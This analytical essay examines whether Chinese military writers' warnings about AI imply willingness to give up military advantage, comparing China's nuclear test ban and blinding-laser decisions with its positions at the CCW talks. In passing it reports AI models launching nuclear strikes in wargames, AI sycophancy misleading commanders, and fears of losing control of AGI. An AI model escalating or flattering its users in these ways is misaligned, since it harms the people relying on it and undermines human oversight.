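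The Lancaster study helps explain why the writers' worries about safety rarely became calls to slow down. The articles it reviewed mentioned the United States more often than all other countries combined. Wang Li, of the state electronics company CETC, wrote that the Americans were trying to widen their lead and that a backward country falls under the control of others. Someone who believes this can think military AI is dangerous and still want China to build it faster. The same belief could also support a mutual limit, since a country that is behind has much to gain if the country ahead agrees to stop.

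### The military's own newspaper

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily, the CMC's official newspaper, published in 2023. He found that 132 discussed military AI, including 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons and 14 on influencing people's thinking.

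Many of the writers described dangers, although Takagi doesn't give a number. Some were private risks. Biased training data could make a weapon malfunction, and ChatGPT and similar models might give almost random answers about military matters missing from their training data. Other dangers were shared. Unmanned weapons could strike first without anyone intending it, and fighting could move so fast that a crisis escalated before political leaders could decide how to stop it.

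Some of the writers wanted a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine does. Others expected the human role to shrink, with AI first advising commanders, then drafting whole operational plans, and finally dominating decisions on the battlefield.

Takagi concluded that the PLA knows the dangers well and is pressing ahead because it thinks AI will create a new form of war. One idea in the newspaper was that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. The writers also reasoned that today's problems might disappear, just as the manure from London's 300,000 horses in the early twentieth century stopped being a problem when cars replaced them. On this view, a fault in today's AI is no reason to wait, because the next generation of weapons may make it irrelevant. The analogy is weak for accidental war, since faster and more capable weapons could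 make that danger worse.

PLA Daily writers most consistently promise that commanders will keep the final say. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number in which writers explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI of any kind rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing the promise was about 5% in 2018 and 6% in 2025. Lim counted phrases by keyword, which measures how often the promise appears but not what each writer meant by it.

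How much the PLA would give up by keeping the promise depends on its reason for making it. On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily argued that commanders can improvise and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within limits set by its algorithms and often lacks originality, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). PLA Daily preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", as quoted by DT Next. If AI is worse at command, the PLA gives up no advantage by keeping people in charge, but this argument no longer holds once AI can command as well as people do.

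A 2025 article that Lim cites gave a different reason: only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument would still apply if AI became better than any general. An army that acted on it would give up some speed to keep human control. But the newspaper also accepts that commanders may give machines limited autonomy as long as the commanders can intervene, which may be impossible in an attack that lasts a few seconds.

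### A general's essay on AGI

In January 2025, PLA Daily devoted a full page to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match human intelligence in all areas. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong and Hu, both of the PLA's National Defense University, discussed dangers that most Chinese military writing on AI leaves out. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed the order awarding Hu a military merit citation.

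Rong and Hu argued that AI does more than improve existing weapons. AGI, they argued, would also speed up scientific progress, and it would affect war far more than mechanization or computer networks did. Better intelligence about the enemy might prevent some wars that begin with a miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI made attack much stronger than defence, the best defence would be to strike first, so each side would have to fear a sudden attack by the other.

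This danger can arise even when weapons work as intended. Suppose China and the United States each had AGI that could reliably disable the other's forces in an hour. Each would know that whichever side waited would lose, so in a crisis both would be tempted to attack first. Careful testing would not remove that temptation, because it comes from the weapons' effectiveness.

The essay also covered loss of control. Rong and Hu quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying he knows of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. They cited wargames in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. They asked whether people could control a powerful AGI but did not claim to know.

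Rong and Hu came closest to the question of giving up an advantage when they asked whether AGI should have the authority to fire weapons. They wrote that AGI would be a much weaker deterrent if commanders withheld that authority, but that machines would decide whether people lived or died if commanders granted it. Later in the essay they insisted that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values. Together, these passages imply that the PLA should accept a weaker deterrent to keep people in charge, but Rong and Hu never drew that conclusion or said whether the Americans would have to do the same.

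They advised the PLA to "boldly embrace" AGI while remaining cautious. They wanted it to study AGI to avoid falling behind, strengthen oversight, and prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy that had AGI. They proposed neither a pause nor an agreement with the United States. Hu had already warned in 2016, in an article that the Lancaster study quotes, that a military that failed to keep up in AI might never catch up, because war might not leave it time.

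Ye Chaoyang, who wrote the editor's afterword to the essay, was blunter than Hu, writing that nobody can halt technological development. PLA Daily returned to this theme in October 2026 with *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, an article on seizing the moment for military intelligentization. It opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' will. An officer who believes this will see little point in promising to hold back.

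The essay on AGI does not seem to have started a debate. Its English translator found no follow-up and noted that PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

### AI that flatters commanders

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's reactions to their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" to a military that increasingly relies on automated systems, Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

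Suppose a commander believes that an enemy brigade is about to retreat and asks his software to assess the situation. A sycophantic model might emphasize the reports that support his view and leave out those that don't. He would then order an advance more confidently, and his staff might not check the assessment because it came from a computer. PLA Daily warned of both tactical and strategic mistakes. A tactical mistake would mostly kill the commander's own troops, while a strategic one, such as a false belief that the Americans would not defend Taiwan, could start a war that harmed both countries.

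The newspaper wanted the PLA to fix the software. According to AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, it called for military models to undergo "anti-flattery" training before deployment, along with tests of whether they stick to the facts under pressure. It also wanted models that assess intelligence to show their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions and the alternatives, and officers to compare several models and keep human oversight. These are good proposals, and a model that failed the tests might reach the troops late or not at all, but the PLA would be giving up an unreliable model to get a more reliable one.

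Three weeks earlier, on 18 May, the same newspaper had complained that soldiers used new technology too little. According to Tiền Phong, PLA Daily reported that troops in some units lacked trust in their equipment, and that some units stored smart and unmanned systems away like treasures instead of using them. It told commanders to use the equipment boldly and train harder with it. The soldiers may have been reasonably cautious, or they may not have known how to operate the machines, but PLA Daily treated their reluctance as a weakness that could lose a war.

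### Why a complaint is not an offer

Suppose a Chinese drone swarm mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones in one test out of twenty. An officer writes that the swarm is too dangerous to use, and the PLA keeps it in storage. The PLA loses no advantage by doing so, since no sensible commander would want the swarm in that condition. Two years later, engineers have reduced the error rate to one in ten thousand. The officer's objection no longer applies, and giving up the swarm would now mean giving up a military advantage. We can't infer from his earlier warning whether he would be willing to do that.

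Most of the warnings in these studies, like the officer's, concern missing data, weak sensors, hackers, software that nobody can explain, and flattering answers from models. Engineers can work on all of these problems, and the writers want them to. A negotiator would be wrong to take the complaints as a sign that China is ready to give up military AI.

Some of the warnings would apply even if the weapons worked perfectly, including Rong and Hu's fear of a first strike and the fear, in the articles Takagi reviewed, that fighting will move faster than political leaders can decide. These fears could support a reciprocal deal, because a side that slowed down alone would be vulnerable to the other. But Bresnick, Takagi and the Lancaster study report no Chinese author who proposed that the PLA give up a working system if the Americans gave up theirs. The Chinese writers' main answer to these dangers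 is human control, which each military can promise without the other's agreement, though an outsider would find it hard to check.

### Do the warnings reach policy?

Bresnick doesn't claim that the writers he read have any influence. Many of them don't work for the PLA, and even those who do may not know about its most advanced systems or be free to discuss them. Because open criticism can damage a writer's career, he treated their recommendations as a sign of problems in the PLA. Their doubts may therefore be stronger than the ones they publish, but an engineer who wants funding also has a reason to write that China is behind.

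Censorship also shapes the newspaper's warnings. Lim found that the military press wrote a great deal about distorted and falsified data but almost never linked it to the purges, according to UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*. Yet an AI system that learned from frightened officers' reports would also learn from what those officers left out. PLA Daily can criticize software that flatters a commander, but asking whether his subordinates flatter him out of fear would be much riskier.

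Some articles may also be meant for foreigners. Bresnick thinks the journals are mainly for Chinese experts, who would notice a false claim about technology. PLA Daily has a wider audience. Within a day of its warning about flattery, a Hong Kong newspaper had reported it in English and Russia's state news agency had reported it in Arabic (Sputnik Arabic, *الجيش الصيني يحذر من خطر كارثي للذكاء الاصطناعي في العمليات العسكرية*, 2026). The editors surely know that foreign analysts read what they publish. A promise that humans will always make the final decision is easy to print and makes the PLA look responsible. Lim therefore treats the promise as evidence of what the PLA has publicly committed itself to, which may not be what its officers believe.

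The PLA's own history is the best reason to think these writers have influence. After the government's 2002 defence white paper announced that war was becoming "informationized", writers in the military press had a lively debate about what that meant. Dahm (2020), a retired American naval intelligence officer, writes in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* that this debate became the foundation of the PLA's doctrine. The 2019 white paper made a similar announcement about intelligent warfare, and another debate followed. Dahm does not regard articles in PLA Daily as authoritative guidance, but he thinks their publication implies the military establishment's tacit approval. Hu, whose university trains the PLA's most senior commanders, is well placed to be heard.

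But in 2002 the leadership chose the direction first, and the writers then worked out the details. If the same happens with AI, the writers may influence how the PLA tests its weapons and how much autonomy it gives those weapons. The precedent gives less reason to think the writers could persuade Xi not to build the weapons at all.

Warnings are most likely to become rules through testing standards, because a binding standard could stop the PLA from accepting a drone until it had passed certain tests. The journal authors Bresnick read said the standardization of intelligent weapons was still at an early stage in 2020–2022. They asked for standards on algorithms and data, and for tests of drone swarms and of how soldiers work with machines. Some added that no test could cover every situation in a future war. The PLA may have adopted such standards since then, and the testing contracts it awarded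 in 2023 and 2024 suggest that at least some units take the problem seriously.

The PLA would give up a real advantage if an ethics rule required human approval for every lethal attack, even where a machine would react faster and make fewer mistakes. A testing standard would not require giving up that advantage. It might keep an unreliable drone out of service for a year or two, but soldiers would then be more willing to use it.

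## Two weapons limits China accepted: nuclear tests and blinding lasers

PLA writers rarely propose giving up a weapon that works, but China's government has accepted limits on weapons before, at least once by overriding the PLA. In 1996 it declared a moratorium on nuclear tests while China's weapons scientists still wanted to continue. It also joined a ban on blinding lasers after a Chinese company had put one on sale. American officials nonetheless tend to doubt that China would accept limits. Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under President Obama, said that China "does not appear the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its nuclear weapons, according to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019).

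### What a test ban costs the side with less data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. A country that complies can still own warheads and build more, but it can't test a new design by detonating it.

Designers can replace some nuclear tests with computer simulations, but they have to check the simulations against past tests. The United States has conducted 1,032 tests and China 45, according to *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014) by Sha Zukang, who was China's chief negotiator for the treaty. An American designer who doubts a simulation can probably find an old test that resembles the new design, but a Chinese designer has far fewer to choose from. The ban therefore limits China more than the United States, at least if China wants new warheads.

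In June 1993 NRDC, an American environmental group, sponsored a visit to Beijing by American arms-control experts, who met about 25 Chinese nuclear weapons experts. The American physicist Richard Garwin told them that a country with a small arsenal could keep it reliable without tests by rebuilding its warheads to the same design, even if each one lasted only ten years. But according to *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, NRDC's record of the meeting, the Chinese scientists wanted to change their designs. They were working on insensitive high explosives, which are less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. They wanted a small number of further tests and weren't sure they could finish by 1996.

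Safety was a reason to keep testing, so a Chinese official who cared only about preventing accidents with Chinese warheads might well have opposed the treaty. Britain and France made a similar argument in the negotiations and asked to be allowed to run safety tests in exceptional circumstances, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

The Chinese scientists also thought the test ban was unfair. The United States and Russia would still have about ten times as many weapons as China, and a ban would freeze that gap. The scientists wanted the two larger powers to stop testing first, without demanding that China stop too. They also wanted every nuclear power to promise, as China already had, not to use nuclear weapons first.

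### Six tests and then a stop

The test-ban negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994 and split the Chinese government. The PLA and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign the treaty, though they did not reject it outright, according to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. They worried that the United States could maintain and improve its weapons without tests while building missile defences, which might leave China unable to retaliate after an attack.

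The Foreign Ministry argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. It also expected the treaty to encourage American and Russian disarmament and to create peaceful conditions for China's economic growth. The leadership sided with the ministry.

The scientists still got much of what they wanted. China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, more than twice its usual pace, and sometimes in months when it had never tested before. Meanwhile, its diplomats asked for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions and objected to the proposed rules on inspections. Gill and Medeiros think these demands probably slowed the talks and gave the laboratories more time. In early June 1996, China announced that it would test once more and then stop, and shortly afterwards it dropped its main objections. It carried out the last test on 29 July and began a moratorium the next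 day.

By then testing was also causing China diplomatic and financial problems. France had finished its tests in January, leaving China as the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grants to China in protest, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had complained about the environmental damage. After China stopped, Japan opened talks on a package of loans worth about $5.3 billion. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) presented the moratorium partly as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, and praised China's weapons scientists at length.

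It is unclear how much China gave up by ending its nuclear tests. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs. China replied that it had mastered the neutron bomb and smaller warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, but if either claim was true, China had less need for further tests than its scientists said. Still, China's laboratories behaved as if each test mattered.

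For the test ban, the answer to three of the four questions is therefore yes. China had an advantage within reach, though only a chance to narrow the gap with the United States. It gave up that chance, and its rivals had to stop testing too. The restraint was real, but safety was not the motive. Gill and Medeiros call it the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese leaders never sacrifice any military advantage, but it doesn't show that fear of a technology would lead them to do so.

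### Pressure, status or a change of mind

A government that signs a treaty it used to denounce may have adapted or learned. It adapts when it keeps its old goals but finds its old behaviour too damaging to its interests. It learns when it comes to see its interests differently, for example by deciding that an arms race makes everyone less safe. A government that has only adapted may go back to its old behaviour once the pressure ends.

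Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, put this choice in the title of a 1996 article on Chinese arms control. He later interviewed more than 120 Chinese and foreign officials and specialists. In *Social States* (2007), he described three ways in which contact with other diplomats can change a government's behaviour. Newcomers may mimic the institution's routines, respond to other members' approval or disapproval, which he called social influence, or be persuaded to believe something new.

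Johnston attributed the decision on the test ban to social influence. On his account, China's leaders wanted other governments to see the country as a responsible power, and condemnation from non-Western countries threatened that status. Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would avoid the condemnation, while the PLA bore the disadvantages. He found evidence of persuasion in a different case, China's growing commitment to a regional security forum in Southeast Asia.

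Disapproval did not always sway China, which refused to sign the 1997 Ottawa Convention against landmines and largely ignored criticism of its human rights record. Ambrosetti (2010), in a review of *Social States*, thinks the landmine case shows how weak a campaign can be when much of it takes place outside ordinary talks between governments.

Ambrosetti also doubts that Johnston can separate reputation from material power. A good reputation brings resources, and powerful states help decide what the rest of the world condemns. Japan's aid freeze supports this objection, since it both rebuked China and cost it money. Gill and Medeiros put more weight on outside pressure than Johnston did, but they too found that Chinese officials justified the decision by national interest, not by a new belief in cooperative security.

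The evidence for learning is thin, but China has acknowledged no nuclear test since 1996, even though Japan restored its aid long ago. China may have wanted to keep the status it gained, or its laboratories may have found ways to manage without large tests.

### A treaty that China signed but hasn't ratified

China signed the test-ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China had insisted that the treaty take effect only if every country able to test nuclear weapons joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations* by Zou Yunhua, a PLA officer on the Chinese delegation. India had voted against the treaty at the United Nations two weeks before China signed, so Chinese leaders must have known that it might not take effect for years. The moratorium, however, required them to give up testing at once.

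The treaty is still not in force, and China hasn't ratified it. Sha blames the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and firmly believes that China would ratify it if the Americans did. SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* likewise suggests that China may be waiting for the United States before it formally gives up the option of testing. Waiting also lets China get credit for supporting the treaty while keeping that option. On either reading, China will not commit itself to stricter limits than the United States accepts.

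The United States and China now disagree about whether China has kept its word on nuclear testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. China's Foreign Ministry told AFP that the claims were outright lies and that the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China.

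Later that month another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, China's test site, and that the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. But Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network, said the station had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart and that the data could not establish what caused them.

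Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre. American officials have instead pressed China about the suspected tests in private talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The United States has also blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognize a "decoupled" nuclear test, which takes place in a large underground cavity that muffles the tremor (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

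The Chinese scientists who met the Americans in 1993 anticipated this problem. They said that explosions below one kiloton could have great military value, that outsiders might not be able to detect them, and that a proper ban should cover them. If the American allegation is true, China stopped the large tests that everyone could detect and secretly continued small ones. Otherwise, China has kept a promise that required sacrifice, under a treaty that isn't yet in force. The public evidence is too weak to show which is true.

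### The ZM-87

China gave up much less by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. In spring 1995 Norinco, the state arms company, exhibited the ZM-87 Portable Laser Disturber at an arms fair in the Philippines. The company advertised injuring people's eyesight as one of the weapon's main uses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). Norinco's specification sheet gave a range of two to three kilometres for eye injuries and ten kilometres for temporary blindness. The weapon weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod.

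The United States was developing similar weapons and had spent more than $400 million on them by some estimates. On 31 August 1995 it ordered fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. His order protected only "unenhanced vision", so it did not cover soldiers looking through binoculars or gunsights, whose eyes the rifle laser could destroy.

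According to Montalvan (2023), in *China -outlaws of the sea*, governments meeting in Vienna agreed on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. China joined, and the United States followed in 2009. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind unaided eyes permanently. Members may still develop and build such lasers. They may also use other lasers against optical equipment, even if this blinds the person using it. Human Rights Watch had asked for a ban on production and a system of verification, but the governments adopted neither.

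China gave up the right to sell the ZM-87 or use it in war. That right was probably not worth much. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American lasers and concluded that the weapons had very little military use. They were heavy and costly, their operators often couldn't tell whether they had hit anything, and guided weapons did most of the same jobs better. Perry found little support for blinding lasers among his senior officers. Chinese officers may have valued the ZM-87 more highly, but Human Rights Watch believed that no country had put such a weapon into full production.

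Armies also had a selfish reason to want the ban, because they could not reliably protect their own soldiers from these lasers. Goggles can block a laser of one known wavelength, but a weapon that fires at several can get past them. An army that blinded enemy soldiers would have had to expect its own to be blinded in return.

Outsiders know about the ZM-87 because Norinco tried to sell it. They have no comparable evidence of how many Norinco built, whether the PLA bought any or what became of them, and the protocol doesn't require China to report any of this.

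China kept making laser weapons. In December 2015 PLA Daily reported that China was updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons", mainly used for blinding targets at short distances or damaging night-vision equipment, as quoted in *China: Military is equipped with blinding laser weapons*. In 2018 RSIS, a research school in Singapore, listed five hand-held models. TWZ's *No, China Hasn't Built A Laser Assault Rifle That Can 'Carbonize' People* (2018) mentioned several reports that Chinese forces had aimed lasers at American pilots.

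These weapons do not necessarily break the protocol, which allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily. But the distinction is hard to apply, because the same beam may dazzle a pilot at one distance and blind him at another. Some eye specialists told Human Rights Watch that nobody could design a laser that blinds only temporarily. Norinco now markets a 50-kilowatt laser weapon, according to the defence publisher Janes.

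China gave up only a small advantage when it accepted the ban on blinding lasers, and it kept lasers for other uses. Its motives were probably humanitarian and diplomatic, and every country that joined accepted the same rule. Because the ban required almost no sacrifice, it is weak evidence of what China would do with a weapon it valued.

### Where China did not hold back

In its 1996 statement on nuclear testing, the Chinese government also appealed to all countries not to develop or deploy weapons in space. On 11 January 2007, the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a ground-launched missile. American forces depend heavily on satellites, so the ability to destroy them gave China an obvious advantage. The test scattered thousands of fragments that still endanger China's satellites and those of other countries. Chinese leaders either accepted this risk or failed to foresee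 it. No agreement at the time required the United States to give up such weapons. In 2022, however, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind, and China voted against a UN resolution that asked other countries to do the same. China is not known to have destroyed another satellite since 2007, perhaps because of the criticism it received or because it had already shown that the missile worked.

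China has more clearly refused to limit its nuclear arsenal. For decades it kept only enough weapons to retaliate. The Pentagon now estimates that it has more than 600 operational warheads and could have over 1,000 by 2030, National Herald reported in February 2026. Trump has asked China to join the United States and Russia in limiting their arsenals, but Beijing replies that its own is far smaller. In the early 1980s it wanted the two superpowers to halve their arsenals before it joined such talks, but by 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead, as Gill and Medeiros noted. The scholars Fravel, Hiim and Trøan attribute the build-up to fear of changes in American nuclear strategy and suggest that China might respond to American restraint, according to *The Arms Controllers Are Back*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator that rejects their advice. China pursued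 an advantage within its reach despite the danger of a nuclear arms race. The proposed limits would also have bound its rivals, but China was asked to accept them while it was far behind.

### How far this carries over to AI

China accepted the test ban once its laboratories had done much of the testing they wanted. A proven warhead design can serve for decades, so a final round of tests made the ban easier to accept. AI has no similar stopping point, because the best model the PLA could obtain before a deadline might look outdated two years later, and the PLA would give up more each year by stopping. A Chinese government that expected a limit on AI might still rush as many systems as possible into service while its diplomats negotiated the text, as it rushed to finish its nuclear tests in 1994–96.

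AI is also harder to observe. Instruments on other continents can detect a large nuclear explosion, and only the smallest tests are open to dispute, as in the case of June 2020. Almost all military software would be similarly hard to check, because a drone looks the same from outside whichever program it runs. China's good record on large tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under an AI limit that its rivals couldn't check.

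In 1996, China could drop its demand that the test ban allow peaceful nuclear explosions because its economy didn't depend on them. An exemption for peaceful AI would cover most of the industry, including the DeepSeek models that PLA units already use. Without the exemption, Beijing would have to restrain its own technology companies, a much larger sacrifice than giving up peaceful nuclear explosions.

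The laser protocol banned one use of lasers and left the technology alone. Governments could similarly outlaw a particular AI weapon that few officers want. But the PLA wants AI to detect ships, merge data and advise commanders, jobs that no other technology does as well, and a ban that narrow would not restrict any of them.

The political conditions have changed too. In 1996 the other four declared nuclear powers had already stopped testing, most of the developing world wanted China to stop, and Japan was withholding aid. The United States has not given up military AI. China is also much richer now, so a freeze on foreign aid would have little effect. Chinese leaders may still care about their standing in the developing world, but that gives critics of a Chinese AI programme little leverage while the United States is building the same thing.

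Chinese negotiators would probably repeat what the weapons scientists said in 1993, that a freeze favours whoever is ahead. If the United States had better chips and models when both sides stopped, it would keep that lead. The test ban shows that China can accept such a freeze when it considers its own force good enough. By 1996 China had what its leaders' statement called a "capable and effective" nuclear force, and they could accept fewer tests because deterrence did not require them to match the Americans. If AI determines which side can find and destroy the other's forces first, whether China's force is good enough will depend on what the Americans have.

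Military resistance is one obstacle that has shrunk since the nuclear test-ban talks. In 1996 the Foreign Ministry had to win an argument against the PLA and the weapons laboratories, and the government made a special effort to console them afterwards. Xi has removed most of the generals who could have led such resistance. If he decided that an AI limit served China, the PLA would find it harder to delay him than it did to delay Jiang Zemin, who was president during the talks.

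## Rules on military AI that China proposed, signed or refused

The ban on blinding lasers is one of five protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or to kill civilians and soldiers alike. For more than a decade, the treaty's members have met in Geneva to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own protocol. China supports one in principle and has twice named the laser ban as the model. It has also taken part in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023 and which cover all military uses of AI. China refused to endorse the declarations from the last two summits.

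Neither set of talks has produced a binding rule, so neither has yet required China to give up a weapon. China's proposals and refusals still show which weapons it would be willing to ban and how much freedom it wants to keep.

### A ban on using but not on building

In December 2016 China told the other CCW members that it supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons, similar to the ban on blinding lasers. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that China left this out of its next position paper, in April 2018. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On the same day the Chinese air force published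 details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

Under such a ban the PLA could still design and store the weapons and train troops with them. It would give up only the right to use them in war, and other countries would not learn whether it had kept its promise until a war began. The laser protocol has a similar gap.

China's announcement made it look better than its rivals while giving up little. At the time, 26 countries supported a ban, while the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain rejected one. Kania suggested that Beijing might want to put pressure on democracies, whose voters care more about killer robots, without restraining its own forces. But she doubted that the PLA would send fully autonomous weapons into battle, because its commanders hesitate to give even their own officers much freedom and the technology was still unreliable. If she was right, China was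 offering to give up weapons its military didn't want.

### Five features, all at once

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which countries should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It listed five basic features of an unacceptable weapon, all of which China had used to define autonomous weapons in 2018.

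We can check a loitering munition against these features. This is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles an area until its software finds a target, and then dives into the target. Suppose this one looks for air-defence radars, and an operator monitors it by radio and can call it back.

| Feature of an unacceptable weapon | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
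| Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, because the operator supervises it |
| Impossible to terminate: nobody can stop it once it has started | No, because the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing: it attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | No, because it looks for radars, even if it sometimes picks the wrong object |
| Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, because its software doesn't change in flight |

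China proposed a legal ban only on weapons with all five features, and the munition has only one of them. It also wrote that the features of an unacceptable weapon should "include but not limited to" these five, so a government could insist on a sixth before agreeing to any ban.

If engineers built the same munition without a radio, so that an enemy couldn't jam the link or use it to locate the operator, nobody could supervise or stop it after launch. It would have three of the five features, but China's ban still wouldn't apply. To be unacceptable, it would also have to attack whatever it found and teach itself abilities that its makers never expected.

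Few commanders would want a weapon like that, since it might well attack their own troops. International humanitarian law (the laws of war) already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A weapon with all five features would already be illegal because it kills indiscriminately, so the new ban would add very little.

The PLA itself has used a much broader definition. Kania found that its 2011 dictionary of military terms defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Both versions of the munition seem to fit that definition, though neither fits the one Chinese diplomats use in Geneva. However, the dictionary is old, and armies often need broader terms than treaties do.

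China's description of acceptable weapons could restrict the PLA more. Such weapons may have a high degree of autonomy, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Only the munition with a radio meets these conditions. The one without a radio isn't unacceptable either, so it falls between China's two categories. If Beijing applied "at any time" strictly, the PLA could not field a drone that kept searching for targets after it lost contact with its operator. Some of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's study wanted drones that depend less on their operators because communication links fail in battle.

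However, China wrote that each country should choose its own measures for the acceptable weapons. It asked countries to show "self-restraint" in research and development, which goes further than its 2018 position, but it did not name any kind of research they should stop.

China also insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, which narrows the talks further. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that China was one of a few countries that took this position, along with Israel, Russia and the United States. Most countries wanted to delete the word, and some feared that it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy equipment.

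China also sees no humanitarian problem in autonomy outside the "killing chain", and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. This exemption would cover much of what the PLA buys, since most of the targeting requests that CSET studied were for finding, identifying and tracking targets. The exemption's limits are unclear, because China elsewhere counts observation as part of the killing chain.

India, Japan and Singapore also preferred a narrow definition. They wanted the talks to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target by themselves, and warned that a looser definition might include ordinary guided missiles. Banning even these weapons would require some sacrifice, because armies want weapons with all three abilities. China's version of the two categories also differs from the more widely supported one, which would prohibit any autonomous weapon that soldiers cannot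 use in compliance with humanitarian law. Under that version, a single serious fault could be enough to prohibit a weapon.

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, reached a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He called China's position "undeniably comfortable" because requiring all five features leaves out many of the weapons China is developing. He found no change to this requirement in China's statements to the expert group through 2025.

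### The conference of November 2026

China says it will support negotiations on a binding treaty when "conditions are mature", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. China can therefore delay meeting its own condition by continuing to disagree about the definition.

In September 2025, 42 CCW members, not including China, declared that they were ready to start negotiating from the draft that a group of government experts had produced. In December, China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with seven abstentions, to adopt a resolution that asked CCW members to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiations". The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

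In October 2026 China abstained again, this time on a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French analyst, described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The CCW's review conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations, began in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to observers taking part. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States wanted a five-year process ending in a non-binding text.

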